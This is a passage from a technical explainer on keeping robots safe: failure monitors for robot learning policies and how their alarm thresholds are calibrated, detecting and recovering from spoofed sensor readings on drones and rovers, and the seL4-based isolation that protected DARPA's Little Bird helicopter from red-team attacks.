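| Separate model | Robometer, further trained on these tasks | 550 ms | 0.92 | Not tested |

The novelty scores lose the most accuracy on new tasks, where nearly everything is unfamiliar. STAC did no better than guessing on these tasks. It was the most accurate method in 4 of 16 comparisons in Xu and colleagues' simulations, but it usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished. The times for STAC and the entropy score presumably don't include generating the extra plans.

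### A threshold from successful runs

Each of these monitors produces a score and needs a threshold above which the score is treated as a sign of failure. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using only successful runs, which are easier to collect than failures because failures are varied and can be dangerous to stage. Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* both use a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because scores in successful runs rise and fall as the robot reaches, grasps and places.

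The engineer first splits the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score *μ*ₜ at each moment *t*. For each run *j* in the second group, the engineer finds the largest amount by which its score exceeded that average at any moment:

*D*ⱼ = max over *t* of (scoreⱼ(*t*) − *μ*ₜ) / *s*ₜ.

The factor *s*ₜ can widen the margin at moments when healthy scores vary more. The engineer then sorts the *n* values of *D*ⱼ from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate *α*. The value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, becomes *h*, and the threshold is

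*μ*ₜ + *h* × *s*ₜ.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second group has 39 runs, *α* is 5 per cent and *s*ₜ is always 1. The position is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so *h* is the second-largest value, say 0.18. If the average healthy score is 0.30 after four seconds and 0.50 after ten, when the robot is doing something harder, the thresholds are 0.48 and 0.68. A score of 0.55 then raises an alarm at four seconds but not at ten.

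The guarantee depends on the next successful run being like the other 39. Its largest excess is then equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. It passes 0.18 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 40, or 5 per cent, chance. That 5 per cent applies to the entire run because each *D*ⱼ is a maximum over the run. A threshold that allowed a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent moments would interrupt more than 99 per cent of successful runs.

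"Like the other 39" is a strong condition. Statisticians call it exchangeability, which means the new run could swap places with any of the old ones without changing the statistics. A different task, new lighting or a retrained policy can break it. With *n* runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5 per cent limit requires at least 19 runs. Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 23 runs for this step on their real robot, and with 12 the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 7.7 per cent.

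The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures at all. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, address this by calibrating on failed runs too. Their method looks for a threshold that meets, with 90 per cent confidence, both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of detecting failures before they happen. If it returns no threshold, the engineer knows before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. On familiar tasks, both limits held whenever the method returned a threshold. But even with false-alarm limits between 15 and 50 per cent, it found no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 test configurations. Few factories would accept a robot that stops during 15 per cent of its good runs, so this is a poor result for the monitors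 themselves.

### Green towels and new tasks

Xu and colleagues tested their two-stage method, FAIL-Detect, on four simulated tasks and two tasks with a real two-armed robot. The real robot had to fold a towel in one task, and set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill in the other. The team used no failed runs to develop the scores or set the thresholds. With the best score for each test, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged) was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot, against 50 per cent for guessing. A user has to pick one score in advance, so accuracy in practice would be somewhat lower.

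The team then changed the conditions. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 cm during the run, and the thresholds from normal runs still worked. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white and grey cleaning towels from training with a green one. With thresholds from normal runs, most of the methods became less accurate and sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms were arguably fair. Thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a robot has no such runs when it first encounters those conditions.

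Failures are harder to detect on tasks the detector wasn't trained on. *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm, and kept three of the tasks out of the detector's training. The AUROC was 0.87 on the tasks used in training and 0.64 on the other three. In one simulation, the policy's activations during failures had clustered in the same region whatever the task, which was the reason to expect the detector to transfer to new tasks. The activations showed no clear separation on the real robot, perhaps because the tasks were more varied. The guarantee on false alarms was also weaker on new tasks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit on two of the five benchmarks but exceeded it on the other three.

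Differences in run length can make a monitor look better than it is. In one of the simulators, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one continues to the time limit. A monitor could separate them perfectly using only elapsed time, so *SAFE* compares runs over equal lengths.

The progress probe relies partly on elapsed time by design. This is reasonable, since a robot far behind schedule probably has a problem, but it makes failures hard to detect early. With a threshold that allowed 5 per cent false alarms, Bhardwaj and colleagues detected none of the simulated failures in the first quarter of the run, 19 per cent by the halfway point and 64 per cent by the end.

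On a real arm, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Spilled beans cover only a few pixels and the arm moves normally while spilling them, so the activations may hardly change. Yet in a separate test, probes that were not trained on the pouring task scored 0.84 on it. Each task had only about ten failures, so these figures are not very stable.

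Later work has focused on detecting failures in time and under changed conditions. *SAFE* treats every moment of a failed run as failing, including the part before anything went wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores individual moments instead. Podolinsky and colleagues train only on the part before the failure, because later images show what a failed run looks like rather than what leads to one. They measured the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. Guessing would give at most 20 per cent. On simulated skills not seen in training, their probe reached 39 per cent and a version of *SAFE* reached 30 per cent. On a new task with a real robot, the two reached 26 and 25 per cent, not far above guessing. *SAFECAST* (2026) keeps the design of *SAFE* but changes the runs used for training and calibration, so that the detector works better when conditions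 change.

A detector can also raise an alarm before the robot makes a mistake. In one simulation, *SAFE* correctly predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector must have responded to the scene or the instruction. A robot warned this early could ask for help before it starts the task.

### RoboMonitor and the dropped reels

Most of these experiments measured whether an alarm was correct, but not whether it helped. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, September 2026) connected a monitor to a robot that could act on its alarms. The monitor is a vision-language model that receives only the instruction and recent camera images. It estimates which phase of the task the robot is in, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete.

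Labelled failures are scarce, so the researchers, most of them at Siemens, trained the model in two stages. It first learned from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, partly by predicting what the cameras would show after a given series of commands. It then learned the phases, failures and completions from 52 or 100 labelled runs across four tasks. The training also penalised predictions that changed from one image to the next without reason. On a standard vision-language model, this kind of training cut false phase changes from 15 to 5 per cent. Such errors matter when other software uses the phase to decide what the robot does next.

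In the test on a real robot, one arm picked up a reel and passed it to a second arm, which placed it in a box. The robot failed 18 times across 40 trials. RoboMonitor detected 15 of the failures and triggered a prepared recovery each time, and 13 of the recoveries worked. The robot completed 35 of the 40 trials. If each failure happened in a different trial, it would have completed 22 without the recoveries. In a simulated sorting task, RoboMonitor detected 11 of 12 failures, all 11 recoveries worked, and the robot completed 39 of 40 trials. RoboMonitor never triggered a recovery by mistake in either test.

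These are good results, but the samples are small. With 18 real failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 60 and 96 per cent. With no false triggers in 40 trials, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

The monitor did less well on a deliberately difficult set of recordings from all four tasks. Average precision for failures is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over different alarm thresholds. The monitor scored 46 per cent on this measure after training on 52 labelled runs and 72 per cent after 100. Robometer scored 59 and 68 per cent after the same training. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general robotics model from Google, scored 33 per cent with a few examples and no further training.

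### How many alarms are real

A limit of 5 per cent on false alarms does not mean that 95 per cent of alarms are real. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with a "nominal confidence" of 1 − *α*, which invites this mistake. The share of real alarms also depends on how often the robot fails. If *π* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures detected and *f* the share of successful runs with a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

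share of alarms that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose a robot fails in 2 per cent of its runs, and its monitor detects 90 per cent of failures but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. In 10,000 runs, the robot fails 200 times and the monitor detects 180 of those failures. It also raises an alarm in 490 of the 9,800 successful runs, so only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27 per cent, are real.

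Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only slightly, to 29 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent. The policy's reliability has the largest effect. If the policy failed in half its runs, 95 per cent of the alarms would be real. Operators may therefore find that a monitor they trusted during development becomes a nuisance once the policy improves, although the monitor has not changed.

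Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the minimum share of alarms that are real from their two limits, and get 58 to 71 per cent. Their false-alarm limits were at least 10 per cent, so these figures require at least 12 per cent of runs to fail. The minimum would be much lower for the same monitor on a more reliable robot.

Whether it is acceptable for only 27 per cent of alarms to be real depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot pauses for two seconds and looks again, 490 unnecessary pauses in 10,000 runs take about 16 minutes in total. If each alarm calls a person, about three out of four calls will be unnecessary. A fast monitor could instead trigger a slower and more accurate one. If the second monitor confirmed 90 per cent of the real alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones, it would pass on 162 real alarms and 49 false ones, so 77 per cent would be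 real. This assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, which is doubtful if both use the same camera.

### Too slow to prevent a collision

RoboMonitor takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to process each set of images. The warehouse robot in the first section moves 30 cm in 0.2 seconds, and it had only 0.29 seconds between the fault and its brake taking hold. One check would use most of that time, and three in a row would take twice as long as the reaction time budget allowed for that step. By comparison, one of the drone safety filters described earlier updated its commands every 4 milliseconds.

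Reading the policy's activations is far quicker, but the policy produces new ones only when it makes a new plan. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations, the probe took 0.12 milliseconds and the policy took 54 milliseconds, and each plan covered 400 milliseconds of movement. If a person stepped in front of the robot just after it made a plan, the monitor would have nothing new to read for almost 400 milliseconds.

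These monitors also learn from whether the robot completed its task, which creates a problem that a faster processor would not solve. If the arm brushes against someone's hand and still puts the reel in the box, the run counts as a success. A monitor that learned from such runs would treat the contact as normal. Its training data may also include no people, since researchers do not stage collisions to collect it.

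Task failures usually allow more time. A dropped reel stays where it fell, so an alarm one second later is still useful, and a false alarm requires little more than a second look. Gao and colleagues note that the useful response time depends on the physical process, and that slow task planning can run alongside fast corrections. On a robot near people, a monitor like RoboMonitor can determine when to retry a grasp, while a simpler, faster check measures the distance to the nearest person and switches to the backup controller as a last resort.

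## Drones and rovers fed false sensor data: checking readings against physics

A robot needs accurate sensor readings to keep its distance from people, but an attacker can falsify those readings without touching the robot. False satellite signals can shift a drone's reported position, and loud sound can disturb its gyroscopes. Engineers call this spoofing or sensor deception. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) cites reports of false satellite signals that affected more than 24 ships in the Black Sea. Ordinary computer security does not stop such attacks, because the robot's software is intact and receives the false readings through its normal channels.

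Voting among duplicate sensors can handle ordinary faults, but it may not help against a false satellite signal, which can reach every receiver on board. The software can still check whether the reported motion is physically possible. If a drone is flying at 5 m/s and its motors are accelerating it at 1 m/s², it should move about 0.5 m in a tenth of a second. If its satellite receiver reports a 3 m jump in that time, either the reading is wrong or an unusually strong outside force has moved the drone.

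### A model of how the vehicle should respond

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, turned this idea into a monitor for existing drones and rovers. They call the relationships that it checks "control invariants", because these should hold as long as the vehicle follows its controller and the laws of physics. The monitor predicts the vehicle's behaviour with two equations:

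*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx* + *Du*.

Here *u* is the target, such as a roll angle (sideways tilt) of 10 degrees. *x* is the vehicle's internal state, *x*′ is its state one step later, and *y* is the roll angle the sensors should report. The matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are fixed tables of numbers that describe how this vehicle responds, given its weight, shape and controller settings.

To find these numbers, the researchers started from textbook equations, which have the same form for all quadrotors and another form for rovers. They assumed that the controller was the common PID type, which corrects an error according to its current size, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. The real control software was often more complicated, but this approximation was good enough. The researchers recorded each vehicle on 20 varied missions, then used standard software to find the numbers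 that best matched the recordings. On one drone, the fit stopped improving after about five missions. A model fitted to one vehicle predicted another's behavior poorly, even when the two were identical drones running different control software.

During a mission, the monitor gives the model the same targets the real controller receives and compares the predicted angle with the reported one. The model runs without sensor readings for a few seconds at a time, so false readings cannot distort its prediction. After each run, the monitor resets the model to the vehicle's reported state.

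Because the model is only approximate, the monitor averages the squared errors over the window instead of reacting to every error. The researchers chose the window's length by aligning the model's response with the real vehicle's and finding the longest lag between them, since a slow model would otherwise look like an attack. They set the threshold at the largest average squared error in any window of the attack-free missions. For the roll angle of the IRIS+, a small commercial quadrotor, this gave a window of 2.6 seconds and a threshold of 91 squared degrees, equivalent to a steady error of about 9.5 degrees.

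Choi and colleagues tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, using four real vehicles and several simulated ones. They used software to imitate three kinds of attack: false sensor readings, altered motor signals and corrupted controller settings. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle. In another 20 missions per vehicle, it detected every attack, taking 0.2 seconds on average. Detection took longer when an attack affected the vehicle's motion more slowly. The monitor detected a disrupted inertial sensor on a drone after 0.1 seconds and false satellite positions on a rover after 0.6 seconds. A sixfold change to a controller setting took 1.1 seconds to detect because the drone lost its balance gradually.

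However, most of these attacks were crude. In a test of different attack strengths, a "10 per cent" attack replaced the roll angle with random values of up to 36 degrees either way, which hardly resembles noise. The monitor also can't detect harmful commands that the vehicle carries out normally, such as an order to fly to the wrong place, which the next section covers.

### Adding up small errors

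A fixed window can also dilute an attack that starts partway through it. Suppose the roll angle matches the prediction for the first half of a window, and an attack then causes a steady error of 12 degrees. The squared error is 144, above the threshold of 91, but the average over the window is only 72. The monitor raises no alarm in that window and then starts a new average from zero.

Quinonez and colleagues replaced the window with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a statistical method for detecting a lasting change. After each sample *k*, the monitor updates a running total:

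*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*).

Here *r*(*k*) is the residual and *b* is an allowance for normal error. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit. Residuals smaller than *b* reduce *S*, but never below zero, so a long period of healthy readings can't offset a later attack.

For example, with *b* = 0.3, a limit of 2 and 50 samples a second, a steady residual of 0.8 adds 0.5 to *S* at each sample. *S* rises through 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 to 2.5, passing the limit at the fifth sample, after 0.1 seconds. A single bad reading with a residual of 1.5 would raise *S* from 0 to only 1.2, and four readings with zero residual would bring it back to 0. The table shows how the delay depends on the size of a steady residual.

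| Steady residual | Added per sample | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nothing | Never |
| 0.3 | Nothing | Never |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 21st sample, 0.42 s |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5th sample, 0.10 s |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 2nd sample, 0.04 s |

### Deviations that look like noise

The first two rows of the table show that a deviation small enough to look like normal error does not raise an alarm, however long it lasts. This limit applies to all such detectors, and no model can remove it completely. Quinonez and colleagues point out that a drone whose motion was perfectly predictable from its commands would not need sensors.

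Designers can shrink the blind spot by reducing *b* or the limit, but then ordinary disturbances cause more false alarms. In the example, suppose healthy residuals are usually around 0.2 and a gust of wind raises them to 0.4. The alarm goes off after 0.42 seconds, as it would for an attack that raised them to the same level.

The share of attacks detected is a poor measure of how well a detector limits an attacker who keeps the deviations small. A more useful measure is how far the attacker can push the robot off course before triggering an alarm, for a given rate of false alarms. Whether that distance is acceptable depends on the surroundings. An undetected error of five metres may not matter over open farmland, but it could send a delivery drone into a building.

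### How SAVIOR and PID-Piper reduced the distance

SAVIOR combines the cumulative sum with a more accurate model. The equations of Choi and colleagues are linear, so doubling the input doubles the response, but real drones do not behave like this in sharp manoeuvres. For example, a drone that holds its height while tilted at an angle *θ* accelerates sideways at *g* tan *θ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A linear model replaces tan *θ* with *θ*, which is about 1 per cent too low at 10 degrees but 17 per cent too low at 40 degrees. SAVIOR uses 12 nonlinear equations for the drone's position, speed, angles and turning rates. These equations have the same form for every quadrotor, and the engineer fits only a few values, such as mass and thrust, from recorded flights.

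With this model, SAVIOR detected nearly all of the test attacks on a drone, and its false-alarm rate was below 2 per cent. At the same detection rate, the earlier linear method had a false-alarm rate of about 40 per cent. In another test, the researchers falsified the drone's altitude for 20 seconds while keeping the deviation below each detector's threshold. The drone using the linear method crashed without an alarm. The drone using SAVIOR changed altitude slowly and returned to the correct height when the attack ended.

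A simulated gust still caused a false alarm in the tighter check because its model did not include wind. When the researchers added readings from a simulated wind sensor to the model, the false alarm disappeared, but this adds another sensor to protect.

*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares the outputs of two controllers instead of comparing a sensor with a prediction. The ordinary controller overreacts to false data. In one flight, false satellite signals caused a position error of no more than 0.2 m, but the roll angle swung between −10 and 20 degrees. The team trained a neural network on attack-free missions to reproduce the ordinary controller's output, leaving out the inputs that amplified small errors most, including raw satellite readings. An attack therefore affects the two controllers differently, and a cumulative sum of the difference between their outputs triggers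 an alarm. The network then flies the drone until the outputs agree again.

In simulated straight flights of up to 5 km, small deviations pushed a drone with PID-Piper less than 10 m off course without triggering an alarm, compared with more than 160 m for the control-invariant method. On a different simulated drone, SAVIOR limited the course deviation to 70 m and PID-Piper to 10 m. In 50 m missions with three real vehicles, PID-Piper limited it to between 1 and 3.5 m, compared with 10 to 14 m without protection.

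These comparisons probably favour PID-Piper, since its own developers ran them. The developers attribute much of its advantage to a lower threshold, 18 degrees against 60 for SAVIOR and 91 for control invariants. But the figure for control invariants is an average of squared errors, so it can't be compared with the other two. The distances are better evidence, because they measure the effect on the drone directly.

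Dash and colleagues report no false positives for PID-Piper, but they counted a false positive only if the mission then failed. PID-Piper's backup controller, a neural network, took over unnecessarily in 3 of 30 attack-free missions and completed all three. Unlike the backup in a traditional Simplex design, this network has not been proved safe, so an unnecessary handover carries some risk.

### Finding the false sensor

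As with the landers' residuals, an alarm does not show which source is wrong. The sensor giving false readings is hard to identify because the estimator combines all the readings. A false acceleration reading, for example, also corrupts the estimates of speed and position.

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) presents DeLorean, a system that diagnoses which sensors are under attack after an alarm. It links each physical quantity to a sensor, such as position to the satellite receiver and turning rate to the gyroscope, and checks how much each quantity changes from one time step to the next. The researchers learned the normal range of these changes from attack-free missions, and DeLorean flags a sensor only if two changes in a row are outside that range. On one drone, the limit for changes in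 position along one axis was 3.4 m, so successive jumps of 8 m and 6 m would implicate the satellite receiver. The gyroscope would remain in use if changes in turning rate stayed within their normal range.

In simulated attacks on one to four types of sensor, DeLorean identified the right sensors 95 per cent of the time. Flagging every sensor with a large residual worked 56 to 63 per cent of the time. The second check also reduced false alarms. In 20 attack-free missions with a light wind, the detectors alone would have triggered recovery in 15 to 20 per cent of missions, compared with 5 per cent (one mission) with DeLorean.

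### Flying without the sensor

Once the robot has dropped a sensor, it needs another source for the missing value. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) use "software sensors", which use a model of the vehicle to calculate what a real sensor should read. They tested recovery from attacks on several sensors in six vehicles, including a real quadrotor and a rover, and report that the method prevented crashes.

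Such a prediction becomes less accurate over time. If the estimated acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the error in position after *t* seconds is

½*at*².

A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² puts the position estimate off by 2.5 m after 10 seconds, 22.5 m after 30 seconds and 90 m after a minute. A one-degree error in the drone's estimated tilt is worse, because the software then treats part of gravity as sideways acceleration of about 0.17 m/s². That puts the position off by 8.6 m after 10 seconds and 77 m after 30. A trustworthy speed sensor greatly slows this drift. If the speed is wrong by 0.2 m/s, the position is off by only 6 m after 30 seconds.

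In a test on a real drone, recovery worked better when the drone kept using its unaffected sensors. Dash and colleagues falsified the readings from its satellite receiver and accelerometer during take-off and landing. An earlier recovery method, which ignores all sensors after an alarm, wrongly calculated that the drone was still too low and made it climb to 18 m instead of 10 m. The drone later landed 15 m from its target and about 20 seconds late. With DeLorean, which ignored only the two falsified sensors, the drone stayed within 1.5 m of its planned path during take-off and landed at its destination.

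The table shows the share of simulated missions that ended within 10 m of the destination, grouped by how many of the five sensor types the researchers falsified.

| Types of sensor falsified | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Drop every sensor | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

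PID-Piper worked well when one sensor gave false readings but usually failed when two did. This result is fairly credible because several of the same researchers developed both PID-Piper and DeLorean. The figures for software sensors are less certain. The original code for that method was not public, so the group had to rebuild it to compare it with PID-Piper, and their version may have been weaker.

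When all five sensor types gave false readings, DeLorean could use only its model, and it did no better than the method that drops every sensor. Both still completed 82 per cent of their missions, but the conditions were favourable, with no obstacles, attacks on only part of each route, and trustworthy readings at the start of every mission.

### Attacks that begin long before the alarm

The last condition matters because a model needs a correct starting point. If an attacker has falsified the position gradually, the readings from just before the alarm are false too. In tests on DeLorean's vehicles, a small, persistent error in the satellite-derived position went undetected for up to 15 to 18 seconds. When the researchers falsified every sensor at once, the alarm was raised in under 3.3 seconds.

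DeLorean therefore records the vehicle's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, slightly longer than the slowest detection on each vehicle. After an alarm, it discards the current window and starts from the state recorded at the end of the previous one. The model then has to calculate how the vehicle's state has changed since that point. If the trusted state is 15 seconds old, a constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² puts the estimated position about 5.6 m off before recovery begins.

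The robot also has to determine when it can use the sensor again. Returning to a rejected sensor after several seconds of disagreement might have saved Hakuto-R, but it is dangerous here. If the satellite signal is still false, the robot will replace a roughly correct position with the attacker's. PID-Piper waits until its two controllers agree, which is safer but depends on the same model that failed to detect small deviations.

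### Choosing a safe place to go

Because the estimate gets worse every second, landing may be wiser for a drone than finishing its mission. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) treats the recovery system as the backup controller in a Simplex design. In one example, a drone descends because its satellite receiver reports too high an altitude. The recovery system detects that the reported altitude does not fit the motor commands, replaces it with a prediction and brings the drone back up into a safe range. Using the remaining sensors as well as the model made the recovery slightly more accurate.

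The controller needs a safe destination, which engineers normally have to specify before the flight. But a flat roof that was empty during planning may be crowded when the drone needs it. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose that a language model choose a landing site from the drone's camera images. In their example, two of the four roofs it could choose from are crowded. The language model would only set the boundaries of the landing area, and a conventional controller would fly the drone there. The team also plans a separate verifier, because the model could choose a place that is unsafe or out of reach.

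This part of the design was still a proposal in 2025, and an attacker might also falsify the camera images. The model's speed is another concern. The researchers want to shrink it to under 0.2 billion parameters so that it can run on the drone, and the conventional controller would have to keep the drone stable until the model produces its output.

Other recent methods are designed to recover without relying on a single alarm or a perfect diagnosis. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses probabilities to interpret alarms, treating each one as evidence of an attack rather than proof. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, this approach performed much better than existing estimators, particularly when attacks were long or affected several sensors. Methods based on a Kalman filter's predictions did worse under those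 conditions. The approach has not yet been tested on drones or ground vehicles. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies a safety filter to severe sensor spoofing. It aims to keep the robot safe during the attack, a more modest goal than completing the mission.

### A reference outside the satellite signal

All of these methods can still miss very slow deviations. A false position that drifts at 1 cm/s moves only 60 cm in a minute, far less than the roughly 5 m error common in cheap satellite receivers. Comparing the positions of drones in a swarm may not help, because if the attacker shifts them all by the same amount, the distances between them still look correct.

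*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) addresses this by giving some drones a trusted position reference that does not depend on satellites. The other drones work out their positions by measuring their distance to these "anchored" drones. In simulated 400-second flights with false drift of up to 1 cm/s, the position error stayed at about 0.45 m for the anchored drones and 0.56 m for the rest, while the error in the reported satellite positions kept growing. In another simulation, with eight drones, the satellite positions drifted by 10.1 m, but the recovered positions were off by 0.39 m.

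The error stays small because the drones keep receiving new measurements, without which a model's predictions drift. But the method needs a reference that the attacker can't falsify, and a single drone far from its base may not have one.

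## The Unmanned Little Bird helicopter: containing a hacked component

An attacker who gets code running on one of a robot's computers can do more than one who only feeds it false sensor signals. They can, for example, steal encryption keys or send commands straight to the motors. DARPA, the US defence research agency, worked on this threat in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ended with hackers attacking a full-sized helicopter in flight.

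Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a helicopter about 10 m long that weighs just over two tonnes and can fly itself or carry a pilot. In 2013 DARPA hired a "red team" of professional penetration testers to attack the standard version. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that they broke in within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that they got far enough to crash the helicopter or divert it anywhere they chose.

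The Little Bird has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and flies the aircraft. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs payloads such as a camera. In 2013 the mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ as a single application on Linux. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, an attacker who broke into one part of software built this way could reach all of it, and the red team then moved from the mission computer to the flight computer.

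DARPA also used a small quadcopter with a similar layout, and a video shows an attack on its unprotected version. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how the attackers exploited an unpatched flaw in the camera software, overwrote the encryption keys that protected the radio link, and flew the drone back to their own base. The camera software did not need access to the keys, but nothing on the computer prevented it from overwriting them.

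### Capabilities in the seL4 kernel

The HACMS researchers rebuilt the mission computer on seL4, a very small operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program can use. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, and almost everything else, including most device drivers, runs in separate components outside the kernel.

A component on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability combines a reference to the object with a set of rights over it. For example, a camera component might hold the right to send on one channel, while a gateway component holds the right to receive on it. The camera component cannot stop the gateway because it has no capability for the gateway's thread. It also cannot write to the gateway's memory, because the kernel gives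 each component its own map of memory addresses and the gateway's memory is not on the camera's map.

Klein and colleagues describe these rights more abstractly as a policy *P*, a fixed list of what each component may do to each of the others. The security of the whole design depends mainly on two properties.

The first is authority confinement. Components can pass capabilities to each other in messages, so a captured component might be able to collect more rights over time. Authority confinement rules this out:

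authority(*s*) ⊆ *P* for every state *s* that the system can reach.

Under the first property, no component ever gains a right that is missing from the policy, however long the system runs. Under the second, integrity, nothing a component does, including any request it makes to the kernel, can change data that the policy does not allow it to change. If the camera may only send messages to the gateway, it can change only its own data, the gateway's message buffer and whether the gateway is waiting or running. A further property, confidentiality, limits what a component can read in the same way, which matters for encryption keys.

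### What "proved" means

The researchers proved mathematically that the kernel's code has these properties. They first wrote a specification of the kernel and proved that the C code can never behave in a way the specification does not allow. They then proved that a kernel which follows the specification has the security properties. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every logical step. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) note in *The HACMS program* that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after releasing it.

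The proof covers every possible sequence of requests to the kernel, so the engineers don't need to know how an attacker took over the camera or what the attacker will try next. Testing can't give this assurance, because a tester who sends the kernel a million hostile requests learns only how it handles those requests.

However, the kernel enforces whatever rights it is given, and a running system of this size has tens of thousands of objects and capabilities. One mistake in setting them up could connect the camera to the motors. A tool called CAmkES therefore generates the set-up from a diagram of components and connections, along with a proof that the set-up allows exactly the connections in the diagram. The guarantee is weaker for the start-up program that puts the set-up in place, because the proof covers a precise model of that program, not its code.

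The proofs also apply only to particular processors. When Klein and colleagues wrote their paper, the full set of proofs covered ARMv7, a family of ARM chips. For ARM chips with hardware support for virtual machines, the researchers had proved only that the kernel's code was correct. The Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, which the proofs did not cover. If Boeing kept that processor, the helicopter flew with a kernel of the same design but no proof for its hardware.

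### A single gateway to the flight computer

The quadcopter's mission computer shows how the kernel's properties protect an aircraft. The researchers assumed that the camera was hostile and that its drivers, the older payload software and all outside communication might be compromised. They put Linux, the camera software and the Wi-Fi link in one virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. Everything needed to control the drone runs in separate components outside the virtual machine.

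An encrypted command from the ground station arrives at the radio driver, which passes it through a data-link component to the crypto component. The crypto component holds the keys. It decrypts the command and checks that it came from the ground station. The command goes on to the driver for the CAN bus, the cable to the flight computer, only if the check succeeds. Images travel the other way, from Linux to the crypto component and then to the ground.

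The crypto component is the only gateway to the flight computer, because the policy connects no other component to the CAN driver. An attacker who has captured the camera can't bypass this gateway, and can't repeat the attack in the video because the keys are in memory that Linux has no capability for.

Engineers call a component "trusted" if the safety of the system depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. The table shows how much depends on each part of the quadcopter's mission computer.

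| Part under the attacker's control | What the attacker can do | What the attacker still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, camera and Wi-Fi | Falsify or stop the images | Read the keys or send anything to the flight computer |
| Radio driver or data link | Block or corrupt commands | Forge a command, without the keys |
| CAN driver | Send any message to the flight computer | Read the keys |
| Crypto component | Read the keys and send any command | – |

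The limits on the camera are in force before the attack begins, so the robot doesn't have to detect the attack. The monitors in the earlier sections, by contrast, have to raise an alarm within the reaction time budget. Researchers usually call limiting a component in this way "isolation", in the everyday sense of cutting it off.

### Attacks in flight

The red team tested the rebuilt software after each phase of the programme, with access to the design documents, source code and compiled programs. DARPA reports that the team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt Little Bird from outside and failed. The researchers then gave the team full administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine, as if it had already hacked the camera, but the team could not get out of that virtual machine.

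In February 2017 the Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew itself around nearby hills while under attack. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks from the flight tests. In one, a malicious device in the USB socket for the data-logging drive injected a virus, which tried to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software, simulating code planted by a supplier, tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated restricted airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely. Klein and colleagues write that the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA mentions two test pilots, possibly because there were several flights.

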